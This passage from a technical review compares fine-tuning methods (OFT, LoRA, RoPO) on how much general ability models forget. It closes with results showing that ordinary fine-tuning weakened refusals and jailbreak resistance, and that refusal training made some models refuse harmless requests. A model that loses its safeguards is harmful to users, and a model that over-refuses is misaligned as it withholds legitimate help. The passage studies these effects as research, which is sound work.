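Block size 128 did better, scoring 7.81%, though it should have been at least as bad if larger blocks simply erased more facts. LoRA's scores are just as uneven, at 16.70% for rank 8, 3.80% for rank 16 and 13.80% for rank 32. Chance could explain some of this, since each setting had a single run. It is also plausible that in some runs the model learned to answer in a way that the test marks as wrong. Huang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens in training but ran the general tests with a context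 of 1,024, so a model that had learned to reason at length may have reached the limit before it answered.

Six further tests that Huang and colleagues ran on some of the models strengthen this suspicion. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two candidates fits a sentence, so guessing earns about 50%. After supervised mathematics training, Llama scored 12.71% with full fine-tuning, 12.23% with LoRA at rank 8 and 22.89% with OFT at block size 16. Like the safety-trained Llama's GPQA score, these scores are far enough below guessing to suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer.

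MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge in the set, shows no advantage for OFT on Qwen. After supervised mathematics training, the scores were 29.68% for full fine-tuning, 29.24% for LoRA at rank 4 and 28.88% for OFT at block size 32, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the same OFT model still scored 82.41% on GSM8K. Here too, the format of the answers is a more likely explanation for the low MMLU scores than a loss of nearly everything the model knew.

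OFT's advantage on the general tests may therefore come partly from better preserving the model's habits of answering. Of the five points that separate OFT at block size 32 from LoRA at rank 8 on mathematics, about half come from Natural Questions and most of the rest from IFEval. Preserving those habits would still be useful to a developer, but it fits poorly with the idea that rotation protects knowledge and leaves dispositions free to change, because following a requested format is closer to a disposition than to a fact.

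### A smaller model forgets more

After mathematics training, Llama lost 12.30 points of general ability with OFT at block size 32, 13.20 with full fine-tuning, and 16.46 with LoRA at rank 8. Full fine-tuning thus caused only about one point more forgetting than OFT, but it improved Llama's mathematics by about six points, compared with about three for OFT. LoRA made Llama's mathematics worse. At block sizes 64 and 128, OFT did worse than full fine-tuning on both general ability and mathematics.

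In medicine, OFT at block size 32 lost 12.53 points, against 25.04 for LoRA at rank 8 and 27.00 for full fine-tuning. But Llama's medical accuracy fell by 1.94 points with OFT and 3.10 with LoRA, while full fine-tuning raised it by 2.82. OFT's smaller loss is therefore less impressive, since the training was meant to improve medical accuracy.

Llama's losses also depend on the starting score used. Huang and colleagues list two general averages for the model before fine-tuning, 53.03 and 56.76, which differ mainly because its BIG-Bench Hard score is 49.75 in one and 59.28 in the other. In an earlier workshop version of the study, they used the higher average for medicine, which gave OFT a loss of 16.26 points. The choice shifts every method's loss by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking.

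### Reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several of the model's answers to the same question. Training Qwen on mathematics this way raised its general ability under all three methods.

| Method, Qwen on mathematics | Gain | General change |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +12.27 | +1.71 |
| OFT, block 32 | +12.60 | +1.93 |
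| LoRA, rank 8 | +11.63 | +1.30 |

The gap in general ability between OFT and LoRA shrank from about five points after supervised training to 0.63 after reinforcement learning. On the six further tests, LoRA averaged 67.48%, OFT 66.24% and full fine-tuning 64.73%. So switching from supervised to reinforcement learning mattered far more than choosing between a rotation and a low-rank update.

Other combinations of model and subject gave different rankings. Training Llama on mathematics lowered its general ability by 2.98 points with OFT, 0.85 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning. Training Qwen on medicine raised its general ability by 0.27 points with OFT, but lowered it by 3.75 with full fine-tuning and 4.17 with LoRA. Most of that difference again came from Natural Questions, and none of the three methods improved Qwen's medical accuracy by as much as a point.

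Huang and colleagues extended the Qwen mathematics runs from 200 to 500 steps and counted the problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries. Averaged over the three problem sets, this share fell by 4.9 percentage points for full fine-tuning, 2.9 for LoRA and 1.5 for OFT. These differences rest on very few problems, since full fine-tuning's whole decline amounts to three problems from one 30-problem contest and two from a set of 40.

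### A second group's results

Three of PEFT-Arena's seven authors, Zeju Qiu, Bernhard Schölkopf and Weiyang Liu, also wrote the paper that introduced OFT, so the benchmark is not a neutral test of the method. Nothing in the results suggests they hid unfavorable outcomes, since the published tables contain every complication described above. But inventors usually know best how to make their own method work, so results from other groups carry extra weight.

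In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported three runs in which they trained Qwen on PEFT-Arena's mathematics data using OFT with block size 32. The runs averaged 46.79% on mathematics and 44.33% on the general tests, close to the 46.93% and 44.37% that Huang and colleagues had reported. The general scores had a standard deviation of only 0.07 points, so OFT's small loss in this setting is not a fluke.

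The comparison with other methods is less secure. Zhao and colleagues' figure for full fine-tuning matches the original to the last digit, which suggests that they reused it instead of rerunning the training. They also have a stake in orthogonal methods, because their paper presents a new one.

Restarted tangent orthogonal fine-tuning (RTOFT) trains with the update I + S. Whenever the norm of S reaches a limit, here 0.10, the method restores an exact rotation, merges it into the weights and resets S to zero. This happened about 40 times in each PEFT-Arena run.

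RTOFT lost 2.35 points of general ability and gained slightly more than OFT in mathematics. PEFT-Arena's version of OFT is OFTv2, which uses a shortened series that makes it only approximately orthogonal, so the comparison also tests whether approximate orthogonality is enough to limit forgetting. It was nearly enough on this benchmark. Over three runs, RTOFT's general score averaged 44.62%, a small but consistent improvement over OFTv2's 44.33%.

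When Zhao and colleagues left out the restorations, general ability fell by 13.35 points, slightly more than under full fine-tuning, and the gain in mathematics also shrank. Replacing the finished transforms with the nearest exact rotations recovered only 0.24 points.

A model whose weights were an exact rotation of the pretrained ones forgot about as much as a model trained with no constraint. Preserving the geometry of the final weights is therefore not enough to preserve general ability, as expected from the algebra. The restorations evidently helped by changing the course of training. They may have done so by keeping each step close to a true rotation, but each restoration also resets the trainable parameters to zero, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

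### The learning rate as a rival explanation

If the course of training matters this much, apparent differences between methods may come from their training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that, in supervised fine-tuning generally, researchers usually choose the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step) that give the best score on the new task, and that this choice causes much of the forgetting they report.

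Joshi and colleagues first revisited settings in which earlier studies had found severe forgetting. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on MMLU questions at a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 128, gained 9.34 points on MMLU and lost 33.00 on a set of other abilities. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, it gained 12.13 points and lost nothing on the other abilities. Similarly, when they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, the gentler training setting scored one point lower on the new task and nine points higher on the old ones.

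The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the American bar exam. It covered 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each task, with three random seeds, and tested nine kinds of existing ability. The combination that best balanced learning chemistry against keeping existing abilities gained 34.6 points on the former and lost 1.4 on the latter. The combination with the highest chemistry score gained 2.2 points more but lost 7.1 more.

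Tuning did not remove the trade-off everywhere. On the bar exam, the best balance was a gain of 23.3 points with a loss of 9.9 points in existing ability, and limiting the loss to three points reduced the gain to 7.3. So learning seems to involve some forgetting, at least for this subject and this kind of training.

Joshi and colleagues tested neither LoRA nor OFT, so we can only infer what their results mean for PEFT-Arena. For full fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, the same rate that produced the severe forgetting in Llama, and an even larger batch. Their full fine-tuning figures may therefore overstate how much a carefully tuned run would forget.

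The comparison between OFT and LoRA may be unfair because both used a learning rate of 0.0002, which can have different effects in the two methods. OFT's parameters set angles of rotation, while LoRA's are the entries of two matrices that are multiplied together, so the same rate could be gentle for one and harsh for the other. LoRA at rank 8 may have been trained too hard even though it learned less than OFT. The MMLU example shows that too harsh a setting can reduce learning and increase forgetting at once.

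When Huang and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning, they lowered the learning rate fiftyfold for full fine-tuning and twentyfold for the other methods. These smaller steps may account for part of reinforcement learning's apparent protection against forgetting, though learning rates are hard to compare across such different objectives.

A fair test would try a range of learning rates for each method and compare how much they forget at equal gain. Joshi and colleagues list low-rank fine-tuning among the cases still to be examined, and rotations need to be examined too. Until then, PEFT-Arena supports the narrower conclusion that OFT at block size 32 forgets little under one common recipe. Measuring how far the weights move would not replace such a test, because Joshi and colleagues found that the size of the weight changes did not distinguish the settings that caused severe forgetting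 from those that didn't.

In their results, scores at the highest learning rate also fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response, but by only 3 to 8 on tests with fixed answer choices. After the best-balanced bar exam training, the score on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, barely changed (71.76% to 71.55%), while the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, dropped from 73.26% to 50.40%.

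### Skills and dispositions

Two of Joshi and colleagues' nine retention tests measure dispositions. After the same bar exam training, the model's score on refusing harmful prompts fell from 77.22% to 65.22%, and its score on resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 21.54% to 10.68%. Harmless training reduced refusals here too, even at a setting chosen partly to preserve them.

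PEFT-Arena has no comparable tests. It trains models to solve mathematics problems and answer medical questions, both skills with correct answers, and checks whether they get worse at other skills and at following instructions. Teaching a model to refuse, or to prefer one style of answer, may require different changes to the weights and cause different losses. Huang and colleagues leave safety evaluations to future work, so their results do not establish whether OFT can instill a disposition without causing forgetting, or whether it preserves a model's existing refusals.

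## Tests of why rotations forget less

In PEFT-Arena's supervised runs, OFT at block size 32 forgot less than LoRA at rank 8 for both models and both subjects. OFT's inventors attribute this to OFT preserving the angles between neurons. But OFT might forget less because it changes the model less, or because its changes happen to fall where they do little harm. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that vary one factor while holding the others fixed, and few exist.

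### Removing the constraint

One direct test is to train the same kind of matrix without requiring it to be orthogonal. *ETHER* (Bini, Roth and colleagues, 2024) did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its control, called Naive, multiplies the pretrained weights by a block-diagonal matrix that starts at the identity, as OFT does, but every entry in the blocks can change freely. The lengths of the neurons and the angles between them can therefore change, and Bini and colleagues confirmed that the hyperspherical energy changed.

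They trained both versions on two tasks. In one, the generator learns to draw a particular subject from a few photographs. In the other, it draws a scene to match a map of what should appear where.

| Measure | OFT | Naive |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the subject (DINO) | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| Match to the text prompt (CLIP-T) | 0.241 | 0.245 |
| Overlap with the requested layout (mIoU) | 24.5 | 24.3 |
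| Difference from real images (FID, lower is better) | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The differences are tiny and go in both directions. The two methods diverged at high learning rates, but both worked best over the same range. This is good evidence against the original claim that OFT's stability in image generation comes from preserving the energy.

This is weak evidence about knowledge in language models, because the scores measure how well the generator learned its new task, not what it lost. The match to the text prompt is the closest to a test of retention, since a generator that had forgotten how to draw other scenes would do badly on it. Naive scored slightly higher on that measure. Bini and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, but did not report Naive there. OFT raised that model's MMLU score from 41.81% to 42.92%, so this test showed no forgetting to explain.

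Bini and colleagues argue that distance from the pretrained weights matters more than energy. Their method, ETHER+, multiplies the weights by I − uuᵀ + vvᵀ, where u and v are trainable vectors of length 1. This matrix is generally not orthogonal, but its distance from the identity never exceeds 2. ETHER+ changed the energy even more than Naive, yet it scored 27.3 on layout overlap. However, it also transforms both sides of the weight matrix and trains 0.4 million parameters, compared to OFT's 13.2 million, so distance is one of several possible reasons for its success.

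A simpler demonstration in the same work is more convincing. Bini and colleagues applied random rotations of increasing strength to Stable Diffusion, and the strong ones ruined the images it generated, even though every rotation preserves the angles between neurons.

### The shape of the activations

To look for an explanation, Huang and colleagues ran examples from the three general tests through 20 models they had trained for PEFT-Arena, before and after supervised fine-tuning. They recorded the activations (the numbers a layer outputs) at eight places in the network. Each activation is a point in a high-dimensional space, so a set of examples forms a cloud of points.

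The Procrustes residual measures how much the shape of the cloud has changed. It rotates the new cloud as a whole until it fits the old one as closely as possible, then divides the remaining mismatch by the size of the old cloud:

min ‖X₁R − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖, over all orthogonal R,

where X₀ and X₁ hold the centered activations before and after training. A residual of zero means that the cloud has only rotated. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures whether the layer still treats the same examples as similar to one another. It is 1 if the pattern of similarities is the same and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

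Forgetting correlated with the Procrustes residual at 0.711 and with CKA at −0.761, so models whose activations kept their shape tended to forget less. The averages below come from one matrix in layer 18. MiLoRA and PiSSA are versions of LoRA that start from the pretrained matrix's smallest and largest singular directions, respectively.

| Method | Procrustes residual | CKA | Forgetting (points) |
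|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.128 | 0.934 | 7.81 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.856 | 15.97 |
| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 0.865 | 16.35 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.865 | 17.31 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.440 | 34.56 |

OFT and PiSSA account for much of this pattern. Among the three methods that fall between these two, LoRA distorted the activations most and forgot least. Its residual was at least as large as that of full fine-tuning at all eight places. Using rank correlation, which limits the influence of outliers, lowers the correlation for the Procrustes residual to 0.568, while the correlation for CKA weakens less, to −0.711.

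Even a strong correlation would not show that distorted activations cause forgetting. The 20 models differ in fine-tuning method, starting model, subject and size of update, and a harsh training run could separately distort the activations and lower the scores. The OFT models in this comparison also seem to have lost fewer points than most, since Huang and colleagues report an average loss of 11.20 points for a larger set of 16 OFT models. LoRA's average is nearly the same in both sets. To test for causation, researchers would have to restore the shape of the activations in a finished model and check whether its scores recover.

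The algebra of OFT also doesn't guarantee that activations keep their shape. OFT's output is W₀ᵀ(Rᵀx), so OFT rotates the input before the pretrained matrix stretches some directions more than others. With the neurons (3,0) and (0,1), the inputs (1,0) and (2,0) give outputs that are 3 apart. Rotating the neurons by 90 degrees reduces that distance to 1. A rotation on the other side of the matrix, W₀P, would keep the shape of this layer's outputs exactly, but it would change the angles between neurons. The low residuals were therefore observed in these OFT models but don't follow from the preserved angles.

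For each pair of pretrained singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, Huang and colleagues also calculated uᵢᵀWvᵢ, which measures how strongly the fine-tuned matrix W still acts along the old direction. They scored how unevenly this had changed across directions. Unevenness had a rank correlation of 0.557 with forgetting across 88 models, but only 0.329 across the 76 that had supervised training, because mixing supervised and reinforcement learning runs had made the relationship look stronger than it was.

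### Whether OFT moves the model less

Another of Huang and colleagues' measurements counts against the simplest rival explanation, that OFT forgets less because it barely changes the model. They fed the pretrained model's activations for general examples into the same matrix in layer 18 and measured how much fine-tuning changed the output. The average squared change was 0.78% of the original output's squared length for OFT and 0.12% for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. This means OFT moved the output by roughly 9% of its length, and the others by about 3.5%. Yet the OFT models in this set lost 11.20 points on average, compared with 15.70 for LoRA and 17.31 for full fine-tuning.

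So at this matrix, OFT moved the output further, yet the OFT models still forgot less. This is only one matrix in one layer, and other layers could differ. The result fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that the size of the weight changes did not distinguish harmful training settings from harmless ones.

Within a single OFT model, however, the amount of rotation matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues tested this by "rewinding" models after training. Rewinding shrinks Q, the skew-symmetric matrix that generates the rotation, back toward zero:

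R(α) = (I + √α Q)(I − √α Q)⁻¹.

This gives the fine-tuned model at α = 1 and the pretrained model at α = 0. The square root is needed because α is meant to scale 1 − cos θ, which is proportional to θ² for a small rotation angle θ. At α = 0.4, each small angle shrinks to about 63% of its trained size. The table shows the results for Qwen after mathematics training with OFT at block size 32.

| α | Mathematics (%) | General ability (%) |
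|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 35.30 | 46.97 |
| 0.1 | 43.10 | 48.21 |
| 0.3 | 45.77 | 48.64 |
| 0.4 | 48.10 | 47.53 |
| 0.5 | 46.63 | 46.93 |
| 0.7 | 47.40 | 45.28 |
| 0.9 | 45.00 | 44.32 |
| 1 (unscaled) | 46.93 | 44.37 |

At α = 0.4 the model was better than the unscaled one at both mathematics and general tasks, and it had lost none of its original general ability. The improvement in mathematics may be due to chance, because the score at 0.4 is more than a point above those at 0.3 and 0.5, and the scores at larger α go up and down. The general scores, by contrast, fall steadily from α = 0.3 to 0.9.

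Every model in the table has the same angles between neurons, apart from small errors because the orthogonality is approximate. Preserved angles therefore cannot explain why general ability varies by more than four points along this path. The models differ in how far the neurons have rotated. For a given rotation learned in training, this distance evidently accounts for the variation, and ordinary OFT training rotated the neurons further than it needed to.

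In medicine, rewinding to 0.4 raised general ability from 42.40% to 48.15%, while medical accuracy stayed about the same. Huang and colleagues report that stopping training early gave a worse balance. They also found that later layers had usually rotated much further than early ones. Shrinking every layer's rotation to match the least-changed layer gave 47.83% on mathematics and 46.86% on general ability, and it didn't require searching for the best α.

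The same layer-by-layer rewinding rule also helps LoRA, raising its rank 8 scores from 42.47% to 44.93% on mathematics and from 39.22% to 43.11% on general ability. This brings LoRA within 1.3 points of the unscaled OFT model's general score, so part of the gap between the two in the main benchmark probably reflects how far each recipe moved the weights. With rewinding applied to both, OFT still leads by nearly four points, but the rule does not leave them equally far from the pretrained model.

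Huang and colleagues also tried moving the weights in a straight line from the OFT model back toward the pretrained one, instead of shrinking Q. The straight path passes through matrices that are not exact rotations of the pretrained weights. At α = 0.3, it scored 43.91% on general ability, while the rotational path scored 48.64%. This difference seems at first to favor orthogonality.

The straight-path results are hard to interpret, though. General ability stayed between 43.6% and 44.5% from α = 0.1 to 0.9, even though at 0.1 the weights were nine-tenths of the way back to a model that scores 46.97%. The two paths should also nearly coincide if the rotation angles are small, since the midpoint between a vector and its 10-degree rotation is only 0.4% shorter than the original vector. Either the trained rotations are large or something went wrong in the straight-path calculation. Until someone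 repeats that calculation, the results are weak support for orthogonality.

### Intruder dimensions

A rival account of how fine-tuning methods differ focuses on new directions that LoRA adds to the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. The leading vectors closely matched the old ones after full fine-tuning, but after LoRA some resembled none of them. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions, defined as singular vectors whose cosine similarity with every pretrained singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

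In RoBERTa, a small model, the number of intruders correlated with forgetting at 0.971 across learning rates and training stages. In Llama 2 7B, the correlation was 0.59. Shuttleworth and colleagues then shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix of models that had finished training. In a Llama model trained on mathematics with LoRA at rank 256, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and reduced mathematics accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is better causal evidence than PEFT-Arena's correlations because the intervention changed only one feature of the model.

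Intruders can't be the only cause of forgetting. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders, yet it forgot more than LoRA in Shuttleworth and colleagues' main comparison, even when both had learned the new task equally well. LoRA forgot more when the learning rate was high or when the researchers trained it on six tasks in a row, with each task adding intruders. Intruders therefore explain why some LoRA runs forget more than others, but not why full fine-tuning forgets.

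*VeFA* (2025) objects that fine-tuning may merely reorder the singular vectors, which would lower the cosine between the old and new vectors in the same position even if the model had lost nothing. This is a fair criticism of comparisons that match vectors by position, but Shuttleworth and colleagues' definition involves comparing each new vector with all the old ones, so a reordered vector would still match its original.

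The definition does have a related problem, because a low cosine can indicate a new combination of old directions as well as something foreign to the matrix. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, an equal mixture of all the old singular vectors has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derive a critical strength for each layer from the singular values of its pretrained matrix. They predict that an intruder will appear when the largest singular value of the LoRA update exceeds this threshold. Across 18 LoRA-trained models, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of layers. Using the same typical value for every layer in a model matches that accuracy, but this value is known only after measuring the intruders. The formula needs no such measurement and also ranks the layers by how easily intruders appear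 in them.

This also explains why full fine-tuning has no intruders. It spreads its change over many directions, none of which reaches the critical strength. When Xie and Alanwar compared updates of equal size, layers above their threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Evidently, how concentrated an update is can matter far more than its total size. They measured forgetting by how well the models predicted ordinary text, so answers in the wrong format could not affect the result.

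For OFT, the number of intruders depends on whether one compares input or output singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues compare output singular vectors, which an exact OFT rotation leaves unchanged. Their method would therefore find no intruders after any such rotation, even one that made the model produce noise. On the input side, a rotation of less than 60 degrees keeps the cosine between every singular vector and its original above 0.5, the main threshold that Xie and Alanwar use. If OFT avoids intruders on this side, it is because its rotations are moderate, not because it preserves the angles between neurons.

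Intruder dimensions may thus explain some of OFT's advantage over LoRA, but they can't explain its advantage over full fine-tuning, which produces hardly any of them.

### The missing control

None of these experiments compares rotations with unconstrained changes of the same size in a language model. Zhao and colleagues came closest by training with and without restoring exact rotations, but they did not match the size of the changes.

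*A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) shows why it helps to compare methods that move the weights the same distance, though it tests subspace projection, not OFT. The method confines weight updates to directions chosen from data to protect old abilities. The control used the same number of random directions, with almost the same total weight change (12.1 and 12.2). The language model OPT-1.3B's forgetting score was 0.268 with no constraint, 0.218 with random directions and −0.005 with the chosen ones, so most of the benefit came from the choice of directions. Without the random control, one might have credited the whole benefit to restricting the update.

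The equivalent experiment for OFT would be to fine-tune a language model with OFT and with Bini and colleagues' Naive matrix, using the same data and block size. Each method would need several learning rates, and rewinding could then produce models at many distances from the pretrained weights. Comparing general ability at equal distance and equal gain on the new task would show whether orthogonality helps. If OFT still forgot less, the orthogonality constraint would be the reason. If the two forgot equally, OFT's results in PEFT-Arena would have to come from multiplying the weights instead of adding to them, or from its training settings.

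Two runs that end equally far from the pretrained model may have taken very different steps to get there. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proves an upper bound on how much a model can forget in one step of plain gradient descent, under standard smoothness assumptions. The bound's leading term is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss on the new task. An experiment should therefore record the loss and step size throughout training.

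Researchers could also match the methods on how much they change the model's outputs, measured for instance by KL divergence from the original model on ordinary text. This would test only whether orthogonality does anything that a direct penalty on output changes could not. If orthogonality protects knowledge by keeping those outputs stable, comparing models with equally stable outputs would hide the benefit. Matching on weight distance avoids this problem and tests whether orthogonality helps at all.

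## Experiments that train preferences and refusals under a weight constraint

PEFT-Arena trained models on mathematics and medicine. Preference training and refusal training test more directly whether a model's dispositions can change while its knowledge stays. The main experiment with rotated weights is on preference training. Refusal experiments have mostly used LoRA or subspace projection, neither of which preserves the angles between neurons.

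### Preference training with rotated weights

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, combined DPO with a rotation constraint, to their knowledge for the first time. They designed their method, weight-rotated preference optimization (RoPO), to correct a known fault of DPO. DPO minimizes

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The trained model gives an answer probability π, the starting model gives it π₀, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

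The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Because the preferred answer's probability cannot rise above 1, but the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability can fall without limit, DPO tends to make rejected answers less likely, along with any harmless features they contain. One such feature is the marker that ends an answer, and a model that has learned to avoid it writes answers that are too long. After DPO, Mistral 7B's answers on one test were about twice as long as before.

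Yang and colleagues suspected that this overfitting disturbs the angles between neurons. They ran DPO with several values of β and summed the absolute changes in hyperspherical energy across layers. Smaller values generally came with larger total changes. In the middle and upper layers the energy mostly rose, especially in the query and value matrices, which help move information between tokens.

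This is weak evidence that changed angles cause the overfitting. A smaller β lets all the weights move further, so the energy would change more even if the angles didn't matter. In a revised version of the work, *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning lowered the energy in the first two layers while DPO raised it. They interpret the fall as a sign of learning. If they are right, a constraint that fixes the energy blocks useful changes as well as harmful ones.

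RoPO freezes the query and value matrices and rotates their neurons with Givens rotations. One sparse matrix turns coordinates 1 and 2 by one angle, 3 and 4 by another, and so on. The next turns 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, which carries changes from pair to pair. Two more matrices repeat the pattern in the opposite direction. RoPO also trains one scaling factor per neuron, so it is a form of re-scaled OFT and preserves the angles between neurons. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,190 rotation angles and 4,096 scaling factors, compared with 32,768 parameters for LoRA at rank 4.

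### Win rates and answer length

Yang and colleagues gave pretrained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supervised fine-tuning on conversations, then preference training on a public set of ranked answers. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with GPT-4's on three sets of open-ended questions. The score is the win rate multiplied by the ratio of GPT-4's answer length to the model's, so shorter answers score higher at the same win rate.

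| Method | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Mistral: MT-Bench | Llama: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama: Arena-Hard | Llama: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.15 | 5.40 | 12.81 | 7.54 | 8.70 | 14.10 |
| DPO | 10.19 | 14.71 | 14.78 | 10.75 | 15.35 | 20.86 |
| DPO with LoRA, rank 16 | 10.01 | 11.63 | 17.71 | 10.04 | 16.50 | 13.40 |
| RoPO | 13.03 | 15.85 | 22.84 | 11.38 | 18.63 | 26.20 |

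RoPO has the highest score in every column, but much of its lead over DPO comes from the length weighting. Multiplying each score by the model's average answer length removes the weighting and gives a number proportional to the plain win rate. By that measure, DPO was ahead of RoPO by 1% to 6% in four of the six comparisons, including all three for Mistral, and RoPO was ahead by 17% and 20% in the other two. RoPO still leads LoRA without the weighting. Judges tend to favor long answers, so some correction is reasonable, but this one halves the credit for an answer twice as long.

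In 2025, Yang and colleagues added AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which estimates how a model would score if longer answers had no advantage. On Mistral, RoPO scored 11.4%, DPO 9.7% and DPO with LoRA 6.2%. SamPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length in the loss, scored 11.2% without constraining the weights.

### What the knowledge test measured

To test forgetting, Yang and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of commonsense questions until it stopped improving. They then put it through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on general instructions and tested it on the questions again.

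| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before alignment | 85.04 |
| DPO | 83.84 |
| DPO with LoRA, rank 16 | 84.97 |
| IPO | 85.09 |
| RoPO | 85.43 |

DPO lowered accuracy by little more than a point, so there was little forgetting to prevent. RoPO scored less than half a point higher than LoRA, and Yang and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs. IPO, which changes DPO's loss and leaves the weights unconstrained, also kept all of the original accuracy.

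RoPO looks better when judged on both learning and retention. In the 2025 results, it had the highest accuracy on the old questions (85.4%) and the highest length-controlled win rate (13.7%). LoRA and IPO retained nearly as much, but their win rates were only 9.4% and 7.6%, so they may have forgotten little partly because they learned less.

Scores on the test also depend on both knowledge and habits of answering. After R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, the model scored 25% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing would score about 50%. When Yang and colleagues read some of the poor answers, they found models writing out the content of an option instead of choosing it, or apologizing that they didn't know. They call this forgetting the task format. A model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 57.90%, but it is unclear whether it had been trained on the commonsense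 questions. If it was the starting point for preference training, then DPO recovered 26 points, so most of the supervised model's loss can't have been erased knowledge.

A second experiment, added in 2025, trained Llama on mathematics and then tested it on two sets of commonsense questions. RoPO matched DPO in mathematics, with both scoring 77.3% on GSM8K. On ARC, a set of school science questions, RoPO lost 0.2 points, LoRA 0.7 and DPO 1.7. As in the first experiment, the differences favor RoPO but are small. Neither version of the paper tested refusals of harmful requests or whether the trained preferences survive later fine-tuning.

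### Which part of RoPO helps

Yang and colleagues rotated the other side of the weight matrix to test whether preserving the angles between neurons matters. This version has the same number of parameters but mixes the neurons, which changes those angles. It scored 2.5 points lower on average, although the difference was only 0.09 for Llama on MT-Bench.

Read literally, the formula printed in 2024 swaps the two versions, so that RoPO mixes the neurons and the alternative preserves their angles. This is probably a notation error. RoPO trains 0.0086% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, which fits a rotation on the input side, because Llama 3 8B's value matrices have 4,096 inputs but only 1,024 outputs. The 2025 formula also puts the rotation on the input side.

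Yang and colleagues' comparison measured only how well the models learned the preferences. They did not repeat the knowledge test for the version with changed angles, so the result doesn't show that preserved angles protect knowledge. Bini and colleagues' test of unconstrained matrices in image generation has the same limitation, though in Yang and colleagues' comparison the angle-preserving version learned better.

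Removing RoPO's trainable magnitudes, which leaves an exact rotation, lowered scores by 5.4 points on average, more than rotating the wrong side did. The resulting scores were below ordinary DPO's in all six comparisons. Scores may have fallen because the neuron strengths were fixed, or simply because a third of the trainable parameters were removed. Magnitudes alone can't explain RoPO's success, since DoRA, a LoRA variant that also trains them, scored below RoPO throughout.

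RoPO still seems to be the main test of training a disposition under a rotation constraint. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also deals with safety and the form of weight changes, but it is about preserving a model's existing safeguards during later fine-tuning.

### Refusal training with LoRA

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three instruction-tuned models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. They used full fine-tuning, with and without 12,000 added general examples, and LoRA without them. In the table, attack success is the share of prompts from a separate jailbreak test that got a harmful answer.

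| Model and training | Attack success (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full, refusals only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full, with general examples | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full, refusals only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full, with general examples | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
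| LoRA, refusals only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

The results favor LoRA most clearly on Llama. LoRA and full fine-tuning both stopped nearly all the attacks, but MMLU fell by one point under LoRA and by 45 under full fine-tuning. Results were similar on Mistral 7B, where MMLU fell from 56.81% to 53.36% under LoRA and to 6.25% under full fine-tuning.

MMLU scores of 9% and 6% are far below chance. Mou and colleagues inspected the fully fine-tuned models and found that they refused harmless requests. In these two models, LoRA therefore mostly prevented the disposition to refuse from spreading too far. Qwen's drop of about 11 points in mathematics is harder to explain that way, since it remained almost as large when the training included general examples.

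LoRA also learned somewhat less than full fine-tuning. On Qwen, 7.80% of attacks still succeeded after LoRA and 0.05% after full fine-tuning. The gap was wider with DPO instead of supervised training, at 29.40% for LoRA and 15.95% for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues list only one result for each combination, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate could have matched LoRA.

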